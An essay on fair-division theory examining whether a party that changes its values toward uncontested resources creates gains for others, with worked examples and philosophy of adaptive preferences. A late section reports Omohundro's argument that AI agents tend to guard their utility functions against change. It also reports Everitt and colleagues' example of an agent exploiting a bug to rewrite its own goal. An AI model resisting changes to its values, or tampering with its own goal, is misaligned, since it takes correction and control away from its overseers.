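Under cut-and-choose, A can harm B by moving toward something that B does not want. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai give an example in which the chooser loses because the resources grow. Alice and Bob divide a riverbank 5 units long. Alice values land more the further east it lies, and Bob mostly wants the land around 3.5. Alice cuts at 3, and Bob chooses the eastern piece, worth 7.53 to him. If the riverbank gains another unit of land in the east, Alice cuts at about 3.65, which splits the land Bob wants and leaves him with a better piece worth only 6.11 to him.

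A change in the cutter's values can move the cut in the same way. Suppose there are three regions in a row and B wants only the middle one. A is the cutter and values the regions at (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). To make two pieces that it values equally, A puts the left region and a fifth of the middle one on one side. B takes the other side and gets 0.8.

Suppose A comes to care less about the middle region and more about the right one, so that its valuation is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). A now cuts through the centre of the middle region, and B's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though A has shifted toward an uncontested region, which should reduce conflict. A still gets 0.5 by its adopted values. If A's interest in the middle region falls further, giving a valuation of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), A cuts at the right edge of that region and B gets all of it, which raises B's utility to 1.

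The Nash-welfare rule avoids this problem because it isn't limited to one cut. Under all three of A's valuations, it gives B the whole middle region and A the regions on both sides. A's utility, measured by its current values, rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.9.

### When each party must have one connected piece

Parties may have good reasons to want one connected piece; a farmer, for example, can do little with a thousand scattered strips of land. But requiring connected pieces can waste much of the value that different tastes would otherwise create. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out that cut-and-choose is efficient if the only alternatives are other single cuts, but not if the parties could make more cuts.

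Arunachaleswaran and Gopalakrishnan (2018), in *The Price of Indivisibility in Cake Cutting*, calculate how much two parties can lose in this way. In one of their examples, four stretches lie in a row. One party values the first at 1/3 and the third at 2/3, and the other values the second at 2/3 and the fourth at 1/3. They want different stretches, so if each could hold two separate pieces, both would get everything they want. With one piece each, their utilities add up to at most 4/3, and the best envy-free division gives them 2/3 each.

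In general, allowing each of two parties k pieces instead of one can multiply the highest possible sum of utilities by up to 2 − 1/k. The worst cases have many alternating stretches. As the number of stretches grows, the best sum with one piece each falls toward 1, the sum the parties would get if their values were identical. Moving a value system toward uncontested resources may therefore add very little if those resources are scattered among the ones its rivals want.

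Requiring an envy-free division can increase the waste. *Throw One's Cake — and Eat It Too* (Arzi, Aumann and Dombb, 2011) describes a chocolate cake with a thin line of candies across the middle. Alice cares only about the cake and Bob only about the candies. If each gets one piece, the only envy-free division cuts the cake exactly in half, through the candies, so each gets 0.5. Cutting slightly to the left of the candies would give Bob all of them, but Alice would envy his larger piece.

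Alice and Bob can solve the problem by throwing away a little cake from the right end. Suppose the candies lie between 49 and 51 percent of the way along. If Alice and Bob discard the last 2 percent of the cake and cut at 49 percent, Alice gets a utility of 0.49 and sees that Bob has the same amount of cake. Bob's utility doubles to 1, while Alice loses almost nothing.

Arzi and colleagues also construct a cake for four players, where discarding a small interval raises the utility of the worst-off player. Their construction contains an arbitrarily small number, and setting it to 0.01 gives the cake below. Each interval has value for only one player:

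| Part of the cake, from left to right | Intervals in order |
|---|---|
| First block | player 4: 0.25; player 1: 0.2525; player 3: 0.33; player 1: 0.2525 |
| Interval I | player 3: 0.01 |
| Second block | player 4: 0.25; player 2: 0.2525; player 3: 0.33; player 2: 0.2525 |
| Single interval | player 3: 0.33 |
| Last part | player 4: 0.25; player 1: 0.495; player 2: 0.495; player 4: 0.25 |

No two players want the same interval, so all four could have utilities of 1 if their pieces could be scattered. If each player gets one unbroken piece, player 4 cannot get more than 0.25 without causing envy. To get more, its piece would have to reach at least two of the intervals it wants. If those included any two of the first three, the piece would contain everything that player 1 or player 2 wants in one of the blocks. That is worth 0.505 to that player, who would envy player 4.

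The only other option is for player 4 to take both of its intervals in the last part. Its piece is then worth 0.495 to each of players 1 and 2, so each needs at least that much from the blocks. Player 1 must take a piece of the first block that includes player 3's 0.33, and player 2 must do the same in the second block. Player 3 can get 0.33 from the single interval, which would be just enough to avoid envy. But someone must take interval I, and only players 1 and 2 are next to it. Whichever of them gets any of it has a piece worth more than 0.33 to player 3.

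If the players discard interval I, the obstacle disappears. Players 1 and 2 take one block each, player 3 takes the single interval and player 4 takes the last part. Their utilities are 0.505, 0.505, 0.33 and 0.5, and nobody envies anyone. This raises the best minimum from at most 1/4 to nearly 1/3. Arzi and colleagues extend the construction to larger groups, where discarding raises the best minimum from 1/n to nearly 1/3.

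Discarding cannot help in this way if the parties can hold any number of separate pieces, because they could always divide the discarded part fairly and add the shares to what they already have. This would create no envy and leave nobody worse off.

### Ceasing to value a piece

If throwing away an interval can help, a party might get the same result by ceasing to value it. Arzi and colleagues consider only players with fixed values, so this is an inference from their examples. It works in the cake with the candies. Suppose Alice stops valuing the last 2 percent of the cake. She now considers a cut at 49 percent an equal division, so Bob can have all the candies, and he also gets the end of the cake instead of it being thrown away. Alice gets 0.5 by her adopted values and 0.49 by her original ones.

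Whether Bob gains still depends on who cuts. Alice would cut at 49 percent, but Bob, if he did not know her values, would cut at 50 percent as before and get only half the candies. Discarding the end of the cake removes it from Bob's piece whoever cuts, while Alice's change in values makes a better envy-free division possible but does not guarantee it.

In the four-player cake, player 3 would have to change its values. If it stopped valuing interval I and spread that 0.01 evenly over its other three intervals, each would be worth 1/3 to it. Player 1 could then take interval I along with the first block, and player 3 would envy nobody. The minimum would be 1/3, and no cake would be thrown away.

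Player 3 might lose a lot from this change. Another envy-free division of the original cake gives player 3 everything from its interval in the first block through its interval in the second, worth 0.67, which is twice what it would get after the change. Player 4 takes everything to the left, worth only 0.25 to it, and players 1 and 2 share everything to the right. The change raises the best possible minimum but doesn't necessarily make everyone better off. If the parties would otherwise have chosen this division, the change fails the test for a cooperative shift unless player 3 doesn't consider its smaller share a loss.

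A different four-player cake from the same paper gives a better result. Players 3 and 4 value the whole cake evenly. Player 1 places almost half its value on a sliver at the left end and almost half on a sliver at the right end. Player 2 cares mainly about two slivers, one just before the quarter mark and one at the middle. If player 3 or 4 took either end of the cake, its piece would be long enough to make player 1 or player 2 envious. So player 1 has to take roughly the right quarter of the cake and player 2 roughly the left quarter, although they care about almost none of that space. Players 3 and 4 divide the middle half and get about 0.25 each.

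If player 1 stopped caring about the right end, it could take just the sliver at the left end. Player 2 could take the sliver in the middle, and players 3 and 4 could each have nearly half the cake, which would almost double their utilities. Player 1 would no longer care about nearly half of what it used to value, but even by its original values its new share would be worth almost as much as the old one, because it never had more than one of its two slivers.

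All these gains depend on a strict ban on envy. Suppose Alice and Bob chose the single cut that maximises the product of their utilities, whether or not it caused envy. They would cut at 49 percent without any change in Alice's values, because 0.49 times 1 is almost twice 0.5 times 0.5. Alice would value her piece at 0.49 and Bob's at 0.51. Tolerating this small amount of envy would help Bob at least as much as her change of values would.

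## What happens to third parties, and when several value systems move at once?

With two parties, anything that A stops wanting can only go to B. With three, A may move toward something that the third party already wants. In the simplest case, each value system wants one region and nothing else. A and B want the near region, C wants the far one, and nobody wants a third region, which is empty. The Nash-welfare division gives these utilities, with A's measured by its adopted values:

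| Change | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A moves to the far region | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A moves to the empty region | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A and B both move to the empty region | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If A moves to the far region, B gains exactly what C loses, so the shift is not cooperative. A gains nothing from it. If A moves to the empty region, nobody loses and the joint surplus doubles from 1 to 2.

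When each party wants exactly one region, the sum of their utilities equals the number of regions that at least one party wants, because the parties that want a region share all of it. A party that changes which region it wants therefore raises the sum only if someone else still wants the old region and nobody wanted the new one.

### How a move changes prices

In the equal-budget market, each party has a budget of 1, so with three parties the prices add up to 3. At first A and B both spend their budgets on the near region, which costs 2, and C buys the far region for 1. If A moves to the far region, the near region's price falls to 1, so B can afford all of it, and the far region's price rises to 2, so C can afford only half. If A moves to the empty region instead, that region's price rises from 0 to 1, which affects nobody else because nobody else was buying there.

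The equal budgets could come from giving each party a third of each region to trade with. B would then sell far space to buy near space, and C would do the opposite. A's move to the far region makes near space cheaper and far space more expensive, which helps B and hurts C. Thomson gives this as the general reason why a market affects bystanders differently. When one party's preferences change, prices usually change too, which helps bystanders on one side of the market and hurts those on the other.

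### When parties want several regions

Value systems that want some of everything face the same problem. Suppose A changes its weights on the near and far regions from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), while B still wants only the near region and C only the far one. B's utility rises from 0.556 to 0.833, C's falls from 0.833 to 0.556, and A's stays at 0.333.

*Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) shows who gains and who loses in larger groups. Two parties are linked if both hold part of the same good, or if a chain of such shared goods connects them. When A comes to value a shared good more relative to everything else, the parties linked to A through that good lose. Those linked to A only through other goods gain, and parties with no link to A are unaffected.

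If A shifts its values entirely to an empty region, the Nash-welfare rule leaves no bystander worse off, however the bystanders spread their own valuations. Once A wants only the empty region, the others divide everything else as if A did not exist. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show in two steps that A's absence cannot hurt them. If A left with its share, the rule would give each remaining party exactly what it had before. If A's share then went back into the pool, the others would have more to divide, and under this rule extra resources never hurt anyone. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove the same result for a continuous cake.

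A partial move is also safe if A reduces its interest in all the contested regions by the same proportion. Because the scale of A's valuation does not matter, this has the same effect as keeping A's interest in those regions unchanged and enlarging the empty region, which hurts nobody.

But A can hurt a bystander by withdrawing from only one contested region, even if all the weight it withdraws goes to the empty one. Suppose B values the near region at 2/3 and a region that only B wants at 1/3, while C wants only the far region:

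| A's valuation (near, far, empty) | A (adopted values) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, A shifts a weight of 0.1 from the near region to the empty one and cuts its spending on the near region from 0.8 of its budget to 0.5. Of the 0.3 this frees, 0.25 goes to the empty region and 0.05 to the far one, where A now competes harder with C. In the third row, A reduces its interest in both contested regions by a fifth, and both bystanders are better off than at the start.

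Three other conditions matter. First, the region A moves to must be one that no one else values. If C valued it at 0.1 and had been getting it without giving anything up, A's arrival in the original three-party example would reduce C's utility from 1 to 0.9. C's loss is small next to B's gain of 0.5, but the change would no longer be a cooperative shift.

Second, valuations must be additive. Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that for more general preferences, the equal-budget market can leave someone worse off when a party departs. For example, if B had been selling A something A wanted badly, B would lose a good customer when A left.

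Third, the parties must be able to hold scattered shares. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) proves that if everyone must have one connected piece, no efficient and proportional rule can guarantee that the others never lose when a party leaves. Rules that give everyone pieces of equal worth, and make that worth as high as possible, do guarantee this.

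### Should bystanders gain or lose together?

B and C did nothing to bring about A's change of values, so it may seem unfair that one of them gains while the other loses. Thomson formalizes this intuition as a requirement called welfare-domination under preference-replacement. When some parties' preferences change, either all the parties whose preferences stay the same should end up at least as well off as before, or none of them should end up better off. With only two parties, any outcome meets this requirement, because a change in one party's preferences leaves only one bystander.

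Thomson limits the principle to cases where no bystander deserves credit or blame for the change. If B had persuaded A to leave the near region, B could argue that it had earned its gain. The principle compares only parties whose preferences stay fixed, so it does not cover A.

Thomson proves that no rule can meet this requirement and also always choose an envy-free and efficient division in classical economies. In these economies, goods are divisible, everyone prefers more to less, and for everyone a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either one.

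The three-party example gives a short proof for additive valuations that can be zero. Efficiency requires that A and B get the near region and C the far one, and A and B must take half each to avoid envy. So every efficient and envy-free rule gives A, B and C values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. After A's values shift to the far region, the same reasoning shows that B must rise to 1 and C must fall to 0.5. Thomson's theorem holds even if every party places at least some value on more of every good, and his proof uses only two goods and three parties.

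Weakening the ban on envy does not help much. Thomson reports a 2001 result by Kim that the conflict remains even if the rule only has to ensure that no party gets at least as much of every good as another party and more of some good. In the example, this weaker requirement still forces A and B to split the near region equally, because both hold only near space.

Thomson proves a similar theorem for dividing an interval, such as the year in a jointly owned holiday flat, when each party must have one unbroken stretch. No envy-free rule meets the requirement there. The theorem needs no separate efficiency condition because every envy-free division in this setting is efficient. However the parties move the cuts, at least one new stretch must lie inside an old one. The party that gets this new stretch cannot be better off than before, because it did not envy whoever had the old stretch, which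 was at least as large.

These theorems show that under every envy-free and efficient rule, some change of preferences helps some bystanders and hurts others. They do not show that every change does this, or how often it happens. The Nash-welfare rule fails the requirement because of moves such as A's to the far region, but A's move to the empty region helps both B and C. A party that wants to cooperate can look for moves that help every bystander, even without a rule that is safe for all moves.

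Meeting the requirement would not make every change cooperative either. A rule also passes if a change makes all the bystanders worse off.

The conflict disappears when there is only one kind of resource and each party wants a limited amount of it. Suppose there are 12 units, and A wants 8, B wants 6 and C wants 2. The uniform rule sets a common cap, here 5, and gives each party what it wants up to that cap, so A and B get 5 each and C gets 2. If A comes to want only 4 units, B gets all 6 that it wants and C still gets its 2, so no bystander loses and nobody envies anyone.

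If A came to want only 1 unit, the parties would want 9 units in total, 3 fewer than there are. When nobody can throw the excess away, as with a task that someone has to finish, the uniform rule gives C 3 units, more than it wants, while B gains. Thomson shows that the uniform rule is essentially the only efficient and envy-free rule that meets the requirement for changes that don't turn a shortage into a surplus. Parties that could leave spare matter unused would avoid this problem.

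When there are several resources, *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (2025) applies a different condition to each resource separately. If A's amount of a resource does not fall, nobody else's may rise, and vice versa. A's move from the near region to the far one fits this condition, because A has less near space and B has more, while A has more far space and C has less. So a rule can satisfy the condition while one bystander gains and another loses.

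### Egalitarian-equivalent rules

One family of rules does meet Thomson's requirement. It is based on egalitarian equivalence, which Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed in 1978. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is some reference bundle that every party finds exactly as good as its own share. The parties don't receive this bundle, and there may not be enough resources to give everyone a copy.

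To turn it into a rule, the parties fix in advance a path for growing the reference bundle from nothing to everything. The rule picks the division whose reference bundle is as far along that path as possible. With additive valuations, the natural path is one where the bundle always contains the same fraction of every region. Three-tenths of every region is worth 0.3 to everyone, so the rule gives all parties the same utility and is the egalitarian rule for any number of parties.

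Thomson (2006) uses a round cake and a reference slice to give a short proof that such rules meet the requirement, in *Children crying at birthday parties. Why?*. If one child's tastes change, the reference slice can only grow or shrink along its path. The other children all gain if it grows, because each gets a slice as good as the larger reference, and they all lose if it shrinks.

Suppose each party in the three-party example gives 0.1 to the region it cares less about, so that A and B have the valuation (0.9, 0.1) and C has (0.1, 0.9). The Nash-welfare division gives A and B 0.45 each and C 0.9. If A adopts C's valuation, B's utility rises to 0.9 and C's falls to 0.45. The egalitarian rule gives all three 0.474 both before and after the change, so A's change no longer affects C. But C then gets only 0.474 even before the change, instead of 0.9, and the utilities add up to only 1.42 instead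 of 1.8.

When each party wants only one region, the rule wastes resources. A and B cannot have more than 0.5 each, so C must also stop at 0.5, and half of the far region goes unused. Bogomolnaia and Moulin use the same pattern of preferences to show that equality and efficiency can be incompatible. Giving C the unused half would restore efficiency but remove the bystanders' protection from a move like A's.

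Linking the parties' outcomes also spreads harm to third parties. If A, B and C each had a region to themselves and A then moved into B's, the Nash-welfare rule would halve B's utility and leave C's at 1. An egalitarian-equivalent rule would halve both B's and C's, even though A's move doesn't involve C's region.

Egalitarian-equivalent rules can also create envy. Suppose the valuations are (2/3, 1/3) for A, (0.5, 0.5) for B and (0, 1) for C. The only efficient division that gives them equal utilities is this:

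| Party | Share of the near region | Share of the far region | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 0 | 0.444 |
| B | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0.444 |
| C | 0 | 4/9 | 0.444 |

C cares only about far space, but the rule gives B more of it than C, along with a third of the near region. This compensates B for having tastes that take more space to satisfy, since B values a whole region at only 0.5, while C values the far region at 1. The Nash-welfare division instead gives B a third of each region and C two-thirds of the far region, so C has no reason to envy B.

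According to the science magazine Nautilus, two people can always find a division that is efficient, envy-free and equally valuable to both, but larger groups sometimes can't. Thomson's 2007 survey describes economies where every efficient egalitarian-equivalent division gives one party more of everything than another.

### When A and B leave together

In the original three-party example, B has as much reason as A to leave the near region. If both move to the same empty region, each gets half of it, the same as before, and the near region goes unused. Moving only halfway doesn't help either. If both come to value the near and empty regions at 0.5 each, their valuations are still identical, and each still gets 0.5.

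This is a real danger for parties that reason alike and cannot communicate, because whatever convinces A to move will also convince B. They can do better by choosing at random. If each moves with probability p, they end up in different regions with probability 2p(1 − p), and each then gets 1 instead of 0.5. Each party's expected utility is

0.5 + p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. Half the time they still collide.

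Random choice works worse in larger groups that have no spare regions. If n parties each choose one of k regions at random, a given region stays empty with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. The utilities add up to the number of occupied regions, so a party's expected utility is

(k/n)(1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

With ten parties and ten regions this is 0.65. With a hundred of each it is 0.63, and about 37 regions are idle. But ten parties choosing among a hundred regions can expect 0.96 each. The more uncontested regions there are, the less the parties need to coordinate.

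### Taking turns and assigning moves

If A and B can see each other's values, they can avoid a collision by changing one at a time. Once A has left, B has the near region to itself and no reason to follow. This also works for larger groups, as long as there are at least as many regions as parties. Whenever two parties share a region, one of them moves to an empty region. Each move adds an occupied region, so n parties need at most n − 1 moves before each has its own.

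Taking turns creates a surplus only when the turns determine which party changes its values, not when they determine who uses a contested region. Bogomolnaia and Moulin mention time sharing and lotteries as ways to divide something that cannot be cut up, such as a pet or a grandfather's clock. If A and B each used the near region half the time, or drew lots for it, each would have an expected utility of 0.5, the same as from splitting it.

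Changing one at a time is also difficult. If values change slowly, B may start changing before it can tell that A has already started. If both would rather keep their current values, each may wait for the other to go first.

Assigning who moves avoids the waiting. A and B could toss a single coin to decide which of them moves, and each would be sure of a utility of 1, compared with an expected 0.75 when they toss separate coins. An assignment can also keep the mover out of C's region. But it works only if the parties are willing to follow it, and only the loser of the toss has to change what it wants.

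The parties might compensate the one that moves. Thomson analyses a case in which one member of a group must take on a chore and the others can pay in some divisible good. Suppose A, B and a fourth party, D, all want the near region and one of them has to leave. A would need a payment of 3 to be as happy moving as staying, B would need 6 and D would need 9. A should move, because it minds least, but many different payments would avoid envy. B and D could pay A 1 each, which would leave each of the three 1 worse off than if another had moved for free. Or they could pay 2 each, which would leave A 1 better off.

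Thomson's requirement determines how much A is paid. Suppose the parties always pay A as much as they can without making anyone envy it. If B's reluctance rises from 6 to 9, that payment rises from 4 to 6. A gains while D loses by paying more, which violates the requirement because both are bystanders to B's change. Thomson proves that an envy-free rule can meet the requirement only if it leaves the party that takes on the chore exactly indifferent between its own position and the others'. A therefore gets 2, and each party bears a third of A's cost, whatever happens to B's cost.

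This solution requires something that all three parties value and can hand over. If B and D care only about near space, that is all they can offer A, and A will no longer want it once A's values have changed.

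## Is the gain real if judged by the values that were given up?

If the parties' division is already efficient by their original values, no change of values can make one of them better off by those values without making another worse off. This holds even if B can compensate A with something that A still wants.

### Why someone has to lose

Suppose A, B and C have an efficient division of resources, and A then changes its values. The rule now produces a different division of the same resources, one the parties could have chosen before. Suppose this new division is better for B and no worse for C. Then it must be worse for A by A's original values. Otherwise, switching to it would have helped B and harmed nobody, so the first division would not have been efficient.

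An empty region does not change this. It was there before A moved, and by everyone's original values it was worth nothing.

The argument also applies when several parties change their values at once. If A and B both change and C does not lose, A and B cannot both gain by their original values. Suppose A and B want two regions equally, and A agrees to stop wanting one while B agrees to stop wanting the other. Each then gets a whole region, which is worth 0.5 by its original values, the same as half of both regions. If they had preferred different regions from the start, an efficient rule would already have used that difference.

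Choosing at random who changes does not produce a gain by the original values. With additive valuations, a lottery between two divisions gives each party the same expected utility as a single division halfway between them, which was also available. Suppose A and B both want only the near region, and the loser of a coin toss comes to want an empty region instead. By their original values, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so each has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as before. If they toss separate coins, there is a one-in-four chance that both leave and the near region goes unused, which lowers each party's expected utility to 0.375.

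Under the Nash-welfare rule, the equal-budget market also gives a lower bound on A's loss. At the original prices, a party with utility U gets at most U for each unit it spends, so a new share worth V to that party costs at least V/U. With n parties, all the resources together cost n, so the ratios V/U add up to at most n. Each ratio was 1 before the change. Therefore, if nobody else loses, A's percentage loss by its original values is at least the sum of the others' percentage gains.

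In the example where A moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), B rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and A falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the gain and the loss are both 20 percent. Since A cannot lose more than 100 percent, its move can at most double one other party's utility or give several parties gains that add up to 100 percent. If ten parties want the same region and one leaves, each of the other nine gains one-ninth of what it had.

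In some cases, A loses nothing by its original values but nobody else gains, as when it moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2). The argument also depends on an efficient starting allocation, which a rule may not produce if it requires connected pieces or forbids all envy.

### A higher sum is not a gain for everyone

If A and B start with identical valuations, a change can only move value from one to the other. If their original valuations differ, a change can increase the total value, but A still loses.

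Suppose A values the near region at 0.2 and the far region at 0.8, while B values them at 0.1 and 0.9. The Nash-welfare division gives A the near region and three-eighths of the far one, a share worth 0.5 to A, and B's share is worth 0.5625 to B. If A then comes to want only the near region, B gets all of the far one.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 1.0625 |
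| After, by original values | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| After, with A's adopted values | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Judged by the original values, the sum rises by 0.0375 because three-eighths of the far region has passed from A to B, who values that region slightly more. The original Nash-welfare division did not maximise the sum because it left some far space with A for the sake of balance. A's change of values removes that balance. By the same original values, A loses 0.3, or 60 percent of what it had.

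B cannot use its gain of 0.3375 to compensate A. To bring A back to 0.5 by A's original values, B would have to return the whole three-eighths of the far region, which would bring B back to 0.5625. The increase in the sum also depends on the convention that each party's values total 1. If A's utility counted for one-eighth more, the sum would not change, and if it counted for more than that, the sum would fall.

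Most of the apparent joint surplus therefore depends on measuring A's utility by its adopted values. On that measure, the surplus rises from 0.0625 to 0.9.

### The case for judging by original values

A party deciding whether to change its values can judge the change only by the values it has now. Steve Omohundro made this point about artificial agents. His *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) on the paper, he included among them a tendency to preserve the utility function, the rule by which a system ranks outcomes. If an agent that loves books came to want to burn them, it would work against what it had wanted before, so an agent that can foresee this effect will guard against such a change.

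The same reasoning applies to milder changes. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible. It would resist a change that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Likewise, A's original values rank the near region above the far one, and if A came to prefer the far region, it would stop claiming near space.

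Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or have an odd utility function that rewards changes to itself. It might also come to value retribution and let others know, to deter them from harming it. A defeated army might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if the alternative were destruction, and a very poor system might accept money to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products. In these last two cases, the agent expects to do worse by its original goals if it refuses. A is not in that position as long as it can refuse and keep a fair share worth 0.5.

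Everitt, Filan and colleagues state the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, their agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. They compare three ways the agent could evaluate its options.

A "realistic" agent judges the whole future by its current utility function and foresees that its later self will act on whatever function it chooses now. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An "ignorant" agent also judges the future by its current function, but assumes that its later self will keep acting as it would now.

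If A is offered the change to (0.4, 0.6), a realistic A compares 0.5 with 0.4 and refuses, while a hedonistic A compares 0.5 with 0.6 and accepts. An ignorant A doesn't realise that it will claim a different share afterward, so it sees no difference between accepting and refusing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will only make changes to itself that keep its actual choices optimal by its original utility function. A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every situation the highest possible score. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it rewrite its own goal. A hedonistic agent would use the bug to make itself perfectly satisfied whatever happened on the board, but a realistic agent would not, because it would then win fewer games.

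Measuring cooperation by adopted values alone has a serious problem. If A became content with nothing, it would leave both regions to B. A and B would then be completely satisfied, just as they would be if A had come to love a region that B didn't want. Anyone who counts only adopted values needs some reason to prefer that A have a new interest rather than none.

However, the theorems show only what an agent will do if it uses one standard or the other. They do not establish which standard is right, or that A is worse off for having changed. Everitt and colleagues define good performance as a high score by the agent's first utility function, and call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well.

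### The case for judging by adopted values

On many theories of well-being, a person's life goes well if they get what they want, regardless of where the want came from. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) describes the simplest version, on which people's welfare depends on how far the world satisfies their desires. Once A wants the far region and has it, A no longer has the old desire for the near region. Judging A's welfare by that old desire would be like telling a contented adult that their life is going badly because they never became the astronaut they once wanted to be.

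Even a supporter of this view may want to exclude some adopted values. Heathwood says that wanting something can mean either merely being disposed to pursue it or being genuinely attracted to it. If A had only trained itself to head for the far region and found nothing appealing there, reaching it might do little for A's well-being.

A theory of this kind must also decide whether to count the amount of satisfied desire or the proportion. Valuations that add up to 1 record only proportions. Suppose A's interest in the near region had a strength of 6 and its interest in the far one a strength of 4. Then A could reach the valuation (0.4, 0.6) in two ways:

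| A's change | Strength of interest (near, far) | A's share | Satisfied desire | Proportion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4 | half of both | 5 | 50% |
| Comes to care more about the far region | 6, 9 | far region | 9 | 60% |
| Comes to care less about the near region | 2.67, 4 | far region | 4 | 60% |

The division is the same in the last two rows, and so is B's gain. But if we measure A's outcome by the amount of desire it satisfies, A gains from acquiring a new interest and loses from giving up an old one. This measure also explains what is wrong with becoming content with nothing, because a party without desires satisfies none. However, A could raise its score without limit by wanting the far region ever more intensely. The measure also requires comparing the strength of A's desires before and after the change, which the convention of a fixed total avoids.

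### Adaptive preferences and character planning

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1982) uses it in *Sour grapes* to challenge the view that social arrangements should be judged by how well they satisfy people's wants. Keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm if judged by his present preferences. But he has those preferences only because he thinks he can't have the grapes, so they are a poor justification for keeping him away. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive.

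A's case looks like the fox's in that B gets the near region and the division seems fair because A no longer cares about it. It differs in that A could have had half of the near region by keeping its values, whereas the fox could not have had any grapes. A might also decide to move toward an uncontested region, and Elster sharply distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate character planning, the sort that Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The fox's preferences change through a process he neither chooses nor notices, while a person who plans their character sees that they want things they cannot have and sets out to want something else.

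Elster thinks adaptation and planning often have different results. Adaptation tends to go too far and leave people wanting less than they could get, while someone who plans can stop at the right point. Adaptation also usually works by making the unavailable option seem worse, while planning aims to make the available one seem better. For instance, someone in a disappointing marriage could dwell on the faults of the people who turned them down or learn to appreciate their spouse's good points. The last two rows of the table show the same contrast, which gives A a reason to cultivate an interest in the far region instead of suppressing its interest in the near one.

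These differences are only tendencies. Elster says that in general one has to look at how the preference came about. That would be particularly important if B had influenced A, since B benefits from the change. Elster quotes Steven Lukes's view that controlling what other people want may be the supreme exercise of power over them. Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. He thinks oppressed people adapt because constant frustration is hard to bear, even if the result suits their rulers. Either way, A's contentment with the far region would not show that B had treated A fairly.

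Other philosophers have defended adaptive preferences, including ones that people didn't form deliberately. People come to love the work, food and places they have had a chance to know, and it would be odd to call all these attachments irrational. A preference could be worth pursuing if the person approves of it on reflection, whatever caused it. On this view, the fox's dislike of grapes would be suspect only if he would disown it once he understood its cause.

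Reflection is a useful test for A, but it leaves open when A should reflect. A may not approve of its new values before the change, but it may well approve of them afterward, since it will then be using those same values to assess them. A test that requires A to know everything relevant about both regions might be impossible to pass, while almost any values would pass a very weak test, since people can approve of confused preferences too.

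*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences involve another problem, an error in reasoning in which people keep the same reasons in name but change what they mean by them. Suppose A always said that it wanted "room to grow" and meant planets for its people. If it now says that the far region has more room to grow, but means only empty space, it has not found a better way to get what it wanted. A deliberate change need not involve this error if A admits that its aims are different.

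### Preferences about one's own values

A party usually cares about which values it has as well as how far it can satisfy them. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. Paul rates his present life at 0.8, where 1 is the best life he can imagine. He rates life as a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3, because he thinks a life devoted to art is better. But if he became that banker, he would rate that life at 1.

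If Paul's welfare depends on the values he has at the time, becoming a banker raises it from 0.8 to 1. A government using this standard would have reason to help Paul lose his interest in art, even while he desperately wanted to keep it. If his welfare always depends on his artist's values, changing the contented banker back into an artist would count as helping him, although he would see it as a disaster. The same problem would arise for A if someone offered to restore its original values after the change.

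Averaging the two standards has problems too. Voorhoeve considers weighting each set of values by how long Paul holds it. If Paul was an artist for 30 years and then a banker for 10, classes in art appreciation might count as good for him even though he now sees no value in them. For a value system that might last billions of years after changing, the original values would count for almost nothing. Voorhoeve concludes that no standard based on satisfying preferences can fully respect people's views of their own good at all times. He suggests instead using a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure and the ability to develop one's values as one wishes. It is less clear what such a list would contain for rival ideologies that want to use galaxies for different things.

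Some changes avoid this problem because they do not change a party's deeper values. Voorhoeve imagines someone who cares only about pleasure and comes to prefer steak to fish. Her deeper view of what makes a dinner good has not changed, so she can compare each combination of meal and taste by the pleasure it would give her.

Suppose A wants only enjoyment for its people. They would get 6 units from living in the near region and 4 from the far one, but if they learned to like the far region, they would get 9 from it. A then goes from 5 units to 9, and B goes from 0.5 to 0.6. A gains by a standard it held from the start. This doesn't contradict the efficiency argument, because A's valuation of (0.6, 0.4) took its people's tastes as fixed. The division was available before, but not in combination with the new tastes.

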